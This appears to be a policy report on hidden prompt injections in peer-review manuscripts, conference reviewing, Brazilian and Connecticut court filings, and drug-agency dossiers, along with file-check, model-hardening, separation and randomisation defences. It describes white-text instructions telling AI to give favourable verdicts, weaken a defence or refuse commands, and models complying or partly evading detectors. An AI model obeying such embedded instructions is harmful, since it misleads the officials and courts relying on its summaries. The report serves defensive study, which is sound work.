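The choice of model explains only part of the difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash raised its average score from 2.5 to 5 out of 5 in the test by Choi and colleagues but did not react in the test by Bonifazi and colleagues. GPT-5-mini rated every manipulated paper favourably in Keuper's test, but its scores moved by only about a third of a point in the test by Zhu and colleagues. The studies also used different instructions, but three other differences probably matter at least as much.

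The results may depend partly on how the software read the file. Keuper put the instruction directly in the text sent to the model, so the model always received it. In a separate check, Keuper found that programs that extract a file's text pass on hidden words, but programs that read an image of the page do not. Gemini's chat service missed the hidden text in that check. Bonifazi and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.0 Flash resists manipulation, but a model that never received the instruction would have given the same scores. Torrielli and colleagues found Gemini highly susceptible, as did Tomazini and colleagues, so a result for one service may not hold for another version of it or another kind of file.

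Studies also differ in what they counted. Claude 3 Haiku gave the urology paper 4 out of 5 without any hidden instruction but never recommended acceptance, presumably recommending revisions instead. With the instruction, its score rose by one point and its acceptance rate went from 0% to nearly 100%. The effect therefore looks modest when measured by score and almost total when measured by acceptance rate. Compliance is a third measure, because a model can obey a request for a favourable verdict on a paper it would have accepted anyway.

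Tomazini and colleagues always used hidden instructions to push a chatbot away from its first verdict. The four chatbots had first accepted between 82% and 98% of the manuscripts, so about nine in ten of the 720 instructions were for rejection, which no author would want. The 77 instructions for acceptance changed the verdict 58 times (75%). Each chatbot reviewed each manuscript only once under each condition, so some verdicts might have changed without any instruction.

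The study concludes that warnings do not help. When the researchers told the chatbots to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript, the share of changed verdicts fell only from 84% to 77%. But among the 77 instructions that argued for acceptance, it fell from 75% to 40%, and for Claude Opus 4 from 15 cases in 32 to 3. These numbers are small, but they are the closest to an applicant's situation, and they suggest that a warning may help more than the overall figure implies.

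Even after a warning, DeepSeek-V3 flagged the hidden text in only 61% of the manuscripts, and it changed its verdict in 99% of them. Officials could investigate if they saw the flag, but the verdict alone would mislead them.

Asking for a tougher review has an equally mixed record. In Lin's brief test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user asked for criticism. Choi and colleagues found that two of their three models still recommended acceptance every time when asked to be strict, while the third asked for minor revisions to every version. Bonifazi and colleagues told the models to recommend rejection. GPT-4o mini still softened its scores when the paper contained a hidden instruction, but neither version of Gemini changed its scores significantly.

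### What an average can hide

A system can be vulnerable to hidden text even when its average score changes little. The reviewing system that Teo and colleagues built raised its scores for manipulated papers by an average of only 0.26 points, but the scores became about three times as spread out because some papers gained a lot and others lost. The system detected the hidden text in 8 of the 50 cases and treated most of these as severe ethical violations. Teo and colleagues conclude that the text strongly influenced all four systems.

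Other models have also penalized manipulation, so hiding an instruction is risky for an author. In the test by Bonifazi and colleagues, GPT-4o mini gave one paper the lowest score because it detected the instruction. Even without a warning, Claude Opus 4 refused to review 19 of the 180 medical manuscripts, citing ethical violations.

Teo and colleagues suggest that their system detected some of the hidden text because it received each paper both as text and as pictures of the pages, and the instruction did not appear in the pictures. Another system in the test limited the damage by having a second model write the final review from several earlier ones without access to the paper, so the hidden instruction never reached that model. The final review can still inherit bias from the earlier ones, and that system's scores rose by 1.3 points.

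### Model reviewers that accept most papers anyway

A lenient reviewer gives authors less reason to cheat. Keuper told each model that ICLR accepts fewer than 25% of papers and that a paper must be outstanding to be accepted. Without any hidden instruction, GPT-5-mini still rated 54% of the submissions favourably, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94% and Mistral Medium 99%, while human reviewers had rated 43% of the same papers favourably. A hidden instruction could therefore raise Mistral Medium's share of favourable ratings by only one percentage point.

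Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini's ratings would have let in 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected, or 95.8%. That figure is probably too high, because they set the cut-off at a rating of 5, based on the average human scores of accepted papers, but ICLR's form labels a 5 as a borderline rejection. It is more certain that the model overrated weak papers, even though the applicants had done nothing to influence it. Where human reviewers had given an average of 3.5, it rated nearly every paper higher, by about 2.5 points on average, while its ratings of strong papers were close to the human ones.

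Not every model is lenient in every test. Bonifazi and colleagues told their two Gemini models to match each conference's acceptance rate, and the models gave lower average scores than human reviewers did. Choi and colleagues' models accepted only papers that contained a hidden instruction. Leniency depends partly on the request. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act as the harshest critic on the committee, the share of ICLR papers rated 8 fell from 50% to 7%.

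However, a harsher model may not be better at telling good papers from bad. Under the tough request, GPT-5-mini gave 73% of the papers a 6. Bonifazi and colleagues compared accepted and rejected papers from two conferences over four years, and in 15 of 24 comparisons the models' scores did not clearly separate the two groups. Human scores separated them every time, but the comparison favours humans because their scores had helped decide which papers were accepted. An agency can correct for leniency by raising its pass mark, but that does not help if good and bad submissions get similar scores.

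Models also miss errors that nobody has tried to hide. Teo and colleagues inserted contradictions into published papers and had four systems, including their own, write four reviews each. Their own system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in papers' main claims, about four times as many as the next best. The systems did much worse on real papers that their authors had withdrawn because of errors. The best system identified the exact error in 16% of cases, or 26% if a similar complaint counted, and the others identified it in 2% to 9%. Many of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, but the systems' developers had designed them for machine learning. A drug agency would face the same problem if it used a general tool on a specialised dossier.

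### How current the evidence is

Searches in December 2026 found no published test of whether hidden instructions can sway the newest models' verdicts. The manipulation test in the October 2026 benchmark used Claude Sonnet 4 and older GPT models. The newest models in the other experiments date from 2025.

There is some evidence that newer models resist hidden instructions better. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, when hidden text asked for a perfect score, GPT-4o-mini gave one to nearly 57% of the papers and the newer GPT-5-mini to 30%. But Keuper's results are a reason not to assume that more capable models are harder to manipulate. Three openly available models barely reacted to hidden instructions, but in 56% to 70% of cases they also gave ratings that do not exist on the review form. They may have ignored the hidden instructions because they are poor at following instructions in general.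 Keuper suggests that a model that follows instructions precisely could be easier to manipulate.

In the most recent relevant test, ICML's organisers tried hidden instructions on leading models shortly before the paper deadline for the 2026 conference. Most of the models complied more than 80% of the time. However, the instructions only asked the models to include certain harmless phrases. A model might include a phrase and still refuse to change its verdict, so the test is better evidence that hidden text reaches current models than that it can get a paper accepted.

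### Conferences that hide instructions to catch reviewers

ICML ran that test because it was preparing to use hidden instructions on its own reviewers. Its 2026 conference had two policies, one that banned language models in reviewing and one that allowed them for limited help. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and ICML did not apply the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive one. The organisers then added hidden text to every paper, asking any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

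The organisers picked each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned finding the hidden text.

ICML used the hidden instructions to catch 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in connection with papers submitted to the same conference, and ICML rejected the 497 papers involved, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged.

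About 1% of all reviews were flagged, but the true rate of rule-breaking among reviewers under the ban was higher, since only they could be flagged. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that the method was easy to get around and was public for almost the whole review period. It mainly caught reviewers who gave a chatbot the file and pasted its answer into the form.

These cases are the best evidence that hidden instructions work outside the laboratory. Experts gave real papers to tools they chose, the tools followed text the experts had not seen, and the experts submitted the resulting reviews and took responsibility for them. Human approval did not stop the hidden instructions from affecting those 795 reviews. But ICML's method was designed to catch careless reviewers, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an official who reads and edits a summary would miss the same thing.

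NeurIPS used a similar trap in 2026 after banning reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who argues that a trap based on presumed bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

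Reviewers can mistake text hidden by the organisers for the authors' work. Auer found hidden text in a paper he was reviewing, assumed that the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss it online. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who report the text not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who rejects a paper without reporting the text would not get that message. An author could also exploit this confusion, because reviewers who expect the organisers to hide text may ignore text that an author hid.

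According to The Transmitter, the NeurIPS instructions asked for expressions that sound like ordinary academic prose. A reviewer could use such an expression without a model's help, so a match would be weaker evidence of model use than a match with one of ICML's random pairs, unless the organisers combined it with something else. NeurIPS would not discuss the details, saying that this would make the method less effective.

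Nihar Shah told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. Shah is not a neutral judge of the method, since he led the ICML effort and shared the method with NeurIPS. Still, the strongest objections concern secrecy and trust, and ICML partly answered them by punishing only people who had agreed to the ban.

A drug agency has less need to catch its staff using a model, because it gave them the model. It could use the same technique to test the screener, by adding a harmless instruction to a practice dossier and checking whether it changes the summary. If it did this in a real submission, it would risk repeating Auer's mistake and blaming a company for text the agency had added.

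## Hidden instructions in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

Court filings resemble regulatory submissions more closely than papers or résumés do. A party submits a formal document to a public authority and signs for its contents. In Brazil, the officials who read it may have a language model that the authority supplied. Since May 2026, Brazilian judges have fined several lawyers for hiding text meant for such models. In August, a judge in Connecticut penalised a plaintiff for the same thing.

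### The labour claim in Parauapebas

A worker in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, filed an employment claim for R$842,500, including overtime and hazard pay. The defendant never responded. On 12 May 2026 the judge upheld part of the claim and fined the worker's two lawyers because their opening petition contained white text on a white background instructing any AI to contest the claim only superficially and not to challenge its documents.

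The text's most likely target was a chatbot that the defendant's lawyers might use to draft a reply, since it is defendants, not judges, who contest claims. Sagin, who heads a state bar association's AI committee, argues in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the text could also have skewed a draft ruling. The lawyers who inserted the text said they had wanted to protect their client from AI, but the judge treated it as an attempt to manipulate the justice system.

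The court did have a model that the text could have reached, a generative AI tool called Galileu. One regional labour court developed it, and the national labour court council then adopted it. Marques writes in *Prompt injection* that all of Brazil's labour courts use it to help judges and staff draft rulings. Like Elsa, Galileu is an official tool, but drafting a ruling is closer to making the decision than summarising a file is.

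Accounts differ on whether Galileu or the judge found the text. Marques and Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* credit Galileu, and Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon* places the key events before the judge had read the file. Sagin, who quotes the judgment at length, writes that the court noticed anomalies while examining the petition and exposed the text by changing the font colour. The quoted passages don't settle who noticed it first. Galileu may have flagged the text before the judge checked it, but only the judge's check is well supported, so the case is weak evidence that a court's AI can catch hidden instructions by itself.

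The judge relied on two articles of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure. Article 5 requires everyone in a case to act in good faith, and Article 77 allows a fine of up to 20% of the claim for an offence against the dignity of justice. The judge set the fine at 10%, about R$84,250, after weighing the seriousness of the conduct and the need to deter others against the lack of actual harm. The judge also notified the state bar association.

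Article 77 normally leaves the discipline of lawyers to the bar. The judge held that this protection covers legitimate advocacy but not sabotage, and that the worker, who took no part in drafting the petition, should not pay. The judge also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the petition, whether or not any AI read it.

### Later cases, up to the Supreme Federal Court

A lawsuit against a bank in São Paulo involved a clearer attempt to influence a court's own tools. Hidden text in the petition asked AI to grant free legal aid and urgent relief, which only a court can do. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) reports that the lawyer filed the petition in 2025, but the court did not find the text until May 2026. The court said its staff found it through supervised use of AI tools. The law firm said it was still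 looking for the source, because many people draft its petitions.

Later that month, a judge in Ibirité, in Minas Gerais, fined a lawyer R$8,100 for hidden text on all 20 pages of an appeal. Lawyers for the opposing party, a bank, had found the text and told the court. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) reports that in July a labour court in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer after Galileu detected hidden text. AI wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence that Galileu detected the text.

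The Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court, had its first case of hidden text in September. Its technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin to the text in an appeal about a public-sector appointment. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reports that the text ran to more than 400 words, consisted largely of arguments for the appeal, and suggested an outcome. The lawyer admitted hiding it, said the client had not known, and blamed distress that lower courts had not considered the point. On 25 September, Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine the lawyer R$3,242, twice the monthly minimum wage. Zanin also informed the bar and federal prosecutors.

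Five days later Moraes fined a second lawyer R$5,000, in a case arising from the 8 January 2023 attacks on government buildings. *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reports that the court's technical staff had found a hidden line telling AI to refuse commands. A model that obeyed it would probably have refused to work instead of favouring the client. Moraes still found an offence against the dignity of justice, as the Parauapebas judge had.

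The second lawyer denied inserting the line and claimed to have filed a document that a colleague had prepared. The lawyer told Freitas and Ramalho (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado por usar comando oculto de IA em petição*, that nobody at a large firm could establish who wrote what. The lawyer has appealed, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026).

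RedeTV! also gives the widest count so far, 83 cases across state courts, the Superior Court of Justice and the Supreme Federal Court. This unofficial count comes from the television programme Fantástico, which broadcast it on 1 November. The Superior Court of Justice, which hears appeals on federal law, opened an internal inquiry in May. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by 11 November. Adding the two figures would probably count some cases twice.

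### Proseg-IA and the guidance to judges

Some Brazilian courts had prepared for hidden instructions before the Parauapebas judgment. The state court in Rondônia issued advice in 2025, and the research centre of the Minas Gerais courts (CIJMG) followed on 5 May 2026 with *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). The Minas Gerais note distinguishes hiding an instruction, which is deliberate, from citing a case that a chatbot invented, which is usually negligent. Judges can punish hidden instructions as bad-faith litigation or as an offence against the dignity of justice, and can refer them to prosecutors as possible procedural fraud.

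The note tells judges to use AI for limited tasks such as summarising and searching, and never to let it weigh evidence or decide a case. It also says a judge must warn a party before imposing a fine under Article 77, and suggests first asking whether the filing contains a hidden prompt.

The note's sample prompt for judges fits badly with this advice. It sensibly tells the model to report any hidden instruction. But it also tells the model to draft an order that condemns the party and sets the maximum fine. A model that followed the prompt would propose a penalty before anyone had asked the party for an explanation. A busy judge might then sign an order based on text that a scanner or an accessibility tool had added.

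In June the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most of Brazil's courts, issued national guidance in *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026). It endorses Proseg-IA, a programme to protect the judiciary's AI systems from manipulation. The programme includes a national survey of vulnerable systems, a protocol for testing them, purchasing requirements and procedures for responding to incidents. The CNJ wants courts to begin with generative tools that process outside documents. It warns that demanding all the measures at once could lead courts to comply only on paper.

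The CNJ recommends separating visible text from anything hidden or abnormal, and basing summaries on the visible part. Courts should keep the hidden part and record where it came from, because deleting it would protect the model but destroy evidence about the filer. They should also record the discovery in the case file, with details such as the document, the kind of text, what the system did with it and the model version. Both sides then know what happened, and the judge remains free to decide on any penalty.

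The CNJ does not expect human review alone to solve the problem. A summary can look impartial even after a hidden instruction has distorted it, and review can become a formality in a busy court. In its note, the CNJ therefore asks for summaries with fixed fields and references to the source pages, and for training to help staff recognise manipulated output. The FDA faces the same difficulty with its promise that its experts verify everything.

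The Regional Federal Court of the 5th Region, a federal appeals court, has also written a security protocol, known by its Portuguese initials PSPIJ, for lawyers and judges who use AI. Individual courts choose such protocols for themselves, in addition to the national guidance. The state court in Acre adopted both the PSPIJ and the Minas Gerais note in July, in CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

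### A Connecticut judge who read the filing on paper

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In late July 2026 he filed motions containing instructions, in tiny white text, for any AI that read them to agree with the filing and treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error.

According to Bush and Gray, Judge Walter Spader was reading the filings on paper when he noticed unusual white space, and a closer look revealed the hidden text. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits an unnamed person working for the court, but in both accounts a person found it.

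Spader ordered Elliott to explain and warned against concealing text. Elliott then hid more text in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing. Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* quotes Elliott's explanation from the decision. Elliott said that the first text was an audit to see whether the court read the pleadings, that its appearance in a second filing was a copying mistake, and that the later messages were jokes, but Spader did not believe this explanation.

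Elliott told 404 Media that the audit could end in only two ways. Either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the text, or an AI would read the text, which would confirm that the court used one. The first claim was already wrong, since a person had discovered the text without AI. In the second, Elliott overlooked the possibility that an AI would obey the instruction without anyone noticing. For a real audit, Elliott could have hidden an instruction to include a harmless phrase, as ICML's organisers did when they tested their reviewers.

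The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling. Spader held that the attempt itself was wrongful. He did not object to AI itself, and he used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian judgment he cited as an illustration.

Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other side's knowledge. Courts forbid this because the other side cannot answer what it has not seen. Elliott's instruction was hidden from the judge as well, whereas in an ordinary ex parte communication the judge knows what the party said. Spader added that Elliott could have raised the court's possible use of AI openly, and that hiding the instruction was evidence of a malicious purpose.

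Connecticut's new rules on AI did not cover the case, because they require people to verify what an AI produces, and Elliott had tampered with what an AI might read. Spader therefore relied on older duties of good faith and candour and on the court's inherent authority over its proceedings.

Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically but let the lawsuit continue. Elliott must now file on paper, which Spader called the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the problem. Elliott objected that clerks scan paper filings, so faint grey text could still get through. That is possible, but white text on white paper would disappear when printed.

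404 Media also asked ChatGPT to decide the motion, and it ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked about prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the instruction and ignored it. This was a single informal test, and ChatGPT apparently mentioned the hidden text only when asked directly. A clerk who asked only for a summary might have received an accurate one without learning that the filer had tried to distort it.

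### How the cases compare

| Case | Who found the text | Filer's explanation | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parauapebas, May | Judge or Galileu (accounts differ) | Protecting the client from AI | Fine of about R$84,250 |
| São Paulo, May | Court staff using AI tools | Firm was investigating the source | None reported by early June |
| Ibirité, May | Opposing lawyers | Not reported | Fine of R$8,100 |
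| Bahia, July | Galileu, by one account | Not reported | Fine, amount not reported |
| Connecticut, August | Judge reading on paper | An audit, then jokes | Loss of electronic filing |
| Supreme Federal Court, 25 September | Technology office | Admitted it, citing distress | R$3,242 proposed in two votes |
| Supreme Federal Court, 30 September | Technical staff | A colleague prepared the document | Fine of R$5,000 |

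Software may have been the first to detect hidden instructions in several cases, but a judge also found them by looking at white space, and an opponent found them by checking an appeal. Technical staff made both discoveries at the Supreme Federal Court, which suggests that the court no longer relies on judges to notice hidden instructions.

Intent is harder to prove than the Minas Gerais note implies. Hiding text is strong evidence that whoever did it meant to mislead, but it does not show who did it. The Parauapebas judge dealt with this by holding the lawyers who signed the petition responsible for everything in it. That gives lawyers a good reason to check documents before filing them, but it could also punish a lawyer whom a colleague had deceived.

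None of the reports shows that hidden text changed a ruling. In Parauapebas there was no defence for it to weaken, and Zanin and Spader both said they did not use AI for such work. The courts were punishing attempts, and the size of the fines had little to do with how dangerous those attempts were. The Parauapebas fine was about 17 times the one Moraes imposed, mainly because the judge calculated it as a share of a large claim.

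### What the detected cases leave unknown

These cases cannot show how often people hide instructions in court filings. Fantástico counted 83 cases, but nobody has said how many filings the courts examined, so the rate is unknown. The count also depends on how hard the courts look, since a court that never checked would report none. The Superior Court of Justice reported at least 40 affected filings within six months of opening its inquiry.

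The known cases probably overrepresent clumsy attempts, because hidden text is easier to find when it is repeated on 20 pages or leaves a visible gap. São Paulo's court took months to find even a blunt request for a favourable ruling. More careful filers may have escaped notice, but the cases give no basis for estimating how many.

The cases also do not show that hidden instructions rarely work, because successful ones are the hardest to notice. Only 5.5% of Brazilian judges consistently disclose their use of AI, according to CNJ figures reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026), so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model was involved.

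A court could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of filings for differences between the visible and extracted text. If it checked 10,000 filings and found no hidden instructions, the true rate would probably be below about 3 in 10,000, assuming the check was reliable. Sagin points out that Brazil's judiciary already stores billions of documents as plain text, and expects any future audit to find hidden text easily. Finding it may be harder than Sagin expects, because plain text does not record font colour or size. Auditors could search for suspicious phrases but would need the original files to tell whether anyone had hidden them.

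### Which reasoning could apply to an agency

The argument that an attempt is enough would apply well to regulatory submissions. If a drug agency had to prove that a hidden instruction changed its decision, it would need to reconstruct what the model had read and what the reviewer would otherwise have concluded. Under the Parauapebas judge's approach, it would only have to prove that the applicant filed the instruction. The agency would still need a legal basis for acting on the attempt alone, such as a duty of candour or a signed certification, because it lacks a court's inherent authority.

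Spader's comparison with a private communication fits drug applications less well, because drug companies routinely talk to regulators in private and usually no opposing party has a right to reply. It fits planning appeals and other contested proceedings better. But Spader also argued that a filing should contain only what its reader can see, and that argument applies to any official, whether or not a rival company is involved.

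Brazil's offence of procedural fraud might apply directly to some agency filings, since it covers administrative as well as civil proceedings, according to the Minas Gerais note. However, it requires an intention to mislead a judge or an expert, and it is uncertain whether misleading an agency official would count. Sagin notes that lawyers already disagree about whether the offence applies to hidden prompts in court.

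A drug company would probably bear more responsibility for hidden instructions in its application than the client did in the Parauapebas case. The judge there spared a worker who had no control over the petition. A drug company chooses its outside writers, has its own regulatory staff and gains directly from approval, so it has a much weaker claim to be an innocent client. Holding the company responsible for the whole dossier would also give it a reason to check what its contractors added.

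Agencies could more easily adopt the CNJ's practice of recording in the file that hidden text was found than Spader's sanction of requiring paper filings. A note of the hidden text and the model's response would let the applicant explain an innocent mismatch and let a later reviewer check the summary. Requiring paper would burden the agency as much as the applicant when a dossier runs to thousands of pages. Bush and Gray consider the sanction impractical for the US patent office too, partly because the office charges an extra $400 for paper filing.

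Agencies also lack one safeguard that worked in Ibirité, an opposing party with a strong reason to inspect the filings. The bank's lawyers found hidden instructions that the court might have missed. Competitors can read a patent application once the office publishes it, but much of a drug dossier stays confidential, so the agency may be the only reader with a reason to look.

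## Defences in the screening software: file checks, hardened models, randomisation and secrecy

A drug agency can build some defences against gaming into its screening software. File checks and better-trained models mainly target hidden instructions. Randomising the screener or keeping its criteria secret is meant to stop applicants from adapting to it, but either can hurt honest applicants.

### Comparing the file with the visible page

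A file check looks for text that software can extract but a person cannot see. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that first looks for passages resembling known instructions to a model. The tool then makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear, runs character recognition on the image, and reports any suspicious words that are missing from it. A filter that looked only at wording would also flag papers that openly discuss prompt injection, as Murray's does.

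Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted for the ICML 2025 conference. It flagged three (0.09%), all of them false alarms. In two cases the character recognition had failed on non-English letters, and in the third on very small print. In a second test, the tool found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents Murray had collected, mostly CVs and manuscripts.

That perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Murray found most of the documents by searching for phrases from known cases, and the tool looks for similar phrases. ICML's organisers had reported hidden instructions in some accepted papers, yet the tool found none. Authors may have removed the instructions before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

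Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, trained a detector on both the text and the internal structure of PDF files. In a test on computer-generated, one-page documents, it caught 971 of 973 manipulated files but also flagged 78 of 1,946 clean ones (4%). A standard filter that saw only the extracted text caught 25% of the manipulated files. They argue that extracting the text removes the evidence that a passage was invisible.

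Half of the clean files were controls, harmless variants of the documents that the researchers had manipulated. The published accuracy figures imply that nearly all the false alarms came from these controls, at a rate of about 8%. The detector was also weak against some kinds of manipulation it had not been trained on. For one kind of hidden message left out of its training, it scored the manipulated file higher than its control in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that it would work on real-world files.

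### How many flagged files are guilty

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 1 file in 1,000 is manipulated, and a check catches 99% of manipulated files but also flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 files, it catches 99 of the 100 manipulated ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged files, or about 9%, were manipulated.

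The table repeats the calculation with the false-alarm rates from the two studies, assuming the check catches 99% of manipulated files.

| False-alarm rate | Clean files flagged per 100,000 | Guilty share of flagged files if 1 in 1,000 is manipulated | If 1 in 10,000 is manipulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09% (Murray) | 92 | 52% | 10% |
| 1% (the example) | 999 | 9% | 1% |
| 4% (Thienpreecha and Subramanian) | about 4,000 | 2% | 0.2% |

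An agency should therefore care more about false alarms than about the last percentage point of detection. In the example, raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% finds one more offending file, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% prevents about 900 false alarms.

A dossier also contains many files, any of which could trigger a false alarm. If a dossier has 500 files and the errors are independent, a 0.09% false-alarm rate would flag at least one file in 37% of honest dossiers, and a 1% rate would do so in more than 99%. Automatic rejection would be indefensible, but a person can check the flags. At five minutes each, the 1,098 flags in the example would take about 92 hours.

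Invisible text can have innocent causes, including scanned pages, tags for blind readers, leftover comments and template text. Character recognition often misreads the small table notes, Greek letters and chemical symbols that fill drug dossiers, so the rate for dossiers may be higher than Murray's rate for computer science papers.

Some people also hide instructions for reasons other than getting a better verdict. Murray found a manuscript with hidden text meant to catch reviewers who used AI, and CVs with hidden text that asked the model for something absurd. An agency should therefore ask the applicant for an explanation even when the check has correctly found hidden instructions.

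Computing time is a minor obstacle. Murray's tool took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. If the papers averaged 25 pages, the same laptop could check a 50,000-page dossier in about a day and a half.

### Reading only the page image

Alternatively, an agency can give the model images of the pages instead of the extracted text. Text that does not show on the page then never reaches the model, whether it is an instruction, a false claim or a list of keywords. This method needs no list of suspicious phrases, and it cannot produce false accusations because it does not flag applicants.

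The main drawback of character recognition is reading errors. Misreading a 9 as a 0 in the liver table would do more harm than most flattering prose. Software can also read faint print that people would overlook, so Murray's tool blurs low-contrast areas before reading them.

If the model reads only the picture, the agency also never learns that an applicant hid something. Brazil's guidance tells courts to keep such evidence. A drug agency could do the same by giving the model the picture and running a separate file check for the official.

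### Models that resist instructions in documents

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in the material they read. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for successful prompt injections so that the next model can learn to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79% of attacks placed in third-party content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. About 1 in 480 of these attacks succeeded, down from 1 in 27. When users tried to override the developer's instructions directly, the model resisted 99.99% of the time.

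Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did similarly well, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded in 129 tests of the model browsing the web, although with so few tests the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the previous Opus model. Gray Swan's test is more independent evidence, though Anthropic published the results. Gray Swan's figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's are average success rates for single attempts.

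A screener built on one of these models should be much harder to hijack than those in most of the peer-review experiments. However, the tests mostly concern agents, which can be tricked into doing something the user never asked for. A screener can fail less visibly, for example by leaving the nine liver cases out of a summary. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also notes that OpenAI's percentages describe its own test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

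Test results also depend on who does the testing. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found them in 13%. A model that withstands human testers may therefore still be vulnerable, and one trained against GPT-Red may be less prepared for a different attacker. Published defences have often failed against testers who adapt to them. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, a study of AI peer reviewers, such a tester partly evaded a detector that had stopped many simpler attacks.

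Agencies don't pay for this training directly, but they benefit only if they keep their models up to date, and they must retest the rest of the system after each change of model. The figures above also don't cover Gemini, which Elsa now uses, so the FDA would need to run such tests on Elsa itself.

### Keeping documents apart from commands

Developers can also limit what an injected instruction can do if the model follows it. Clearly separating the document from the instructions helped a great deal in Roy and colleagues' experiment on résumés. A stricter design divides the work between two models. The first reads the dossier but can only fill in a form, with fields such as the number of patients who showed signs of liver strain. Ordinary software rejects any entry that is not a number or a page reference. The second model writes the summary from the form and has no access to the dossier.

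If one model reads the dossier and fills in a set of fields, and a second model writes the summary from those fields alone, an instruction in the dossier cannot reach the second model, because no field can hold a sentence. The instruction could still make the first model enter 2 instead of 9, so someone has to check the entries against the dossier. The fields also have to exclude free text, which can pass the bias on, as it did in one of the reviewing systems that Teo and colleagues tested.

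However, a form covers only the questions its designers thought of. If the migraine trial had an unexpected problem, such as patients dropping out for no stated reason, the form might have no field for it.

Separation works best for agents that can send messages or change records, because the software can block those actions whatever the model has read. A screener does not need to do either, and an agency should not let it. The remaining risk is that the screener gives a wrong answer, which separation makes less likely but does not prevent.

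### Choosing by lottery

Applicants can tailor a dossier more easily if they know the exact rule used to assess it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that an authority can sometimes do better by randomising its decisions, even if applicants know the odds.

Their simplest example can be adapted to an agency that gives strong dossiers a light review and weak ones a full review. Half of the dossiers are strong. Every applicant wants the light review, and rewriting a weak dossier to look strong costs half of what a light review is worth. If the agency gives light reviews only to dossiers that look strong, every applicant with a weak dossier pays for the rewrite and gets a light review. The agency then gives half of the dossiers the wrong kind of review, as it would if it reviewed them all the same way.

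Now suppose the agency gives a light review to every dossier that looks strong and to a random half of those that look weak. Rewriting a weak dossier to look strong raises its chance of a light review from 50% to 100%. That benefit exactly equals the cost of rewriting, so applicants have no reason to do it. The agency is right about all the strong dossiers and half of the weak ones, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.

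Braverman and Garg prove a more general result for applicants judged on a single score. They rate a rule by its accuracy minus the effort qualified applicants put into gaming it. By that measure, one of the best rules is always a lottery in which a higher score never improves an applicant's chances enough to outweigh the effort of reaching it, so nobody changes anything.

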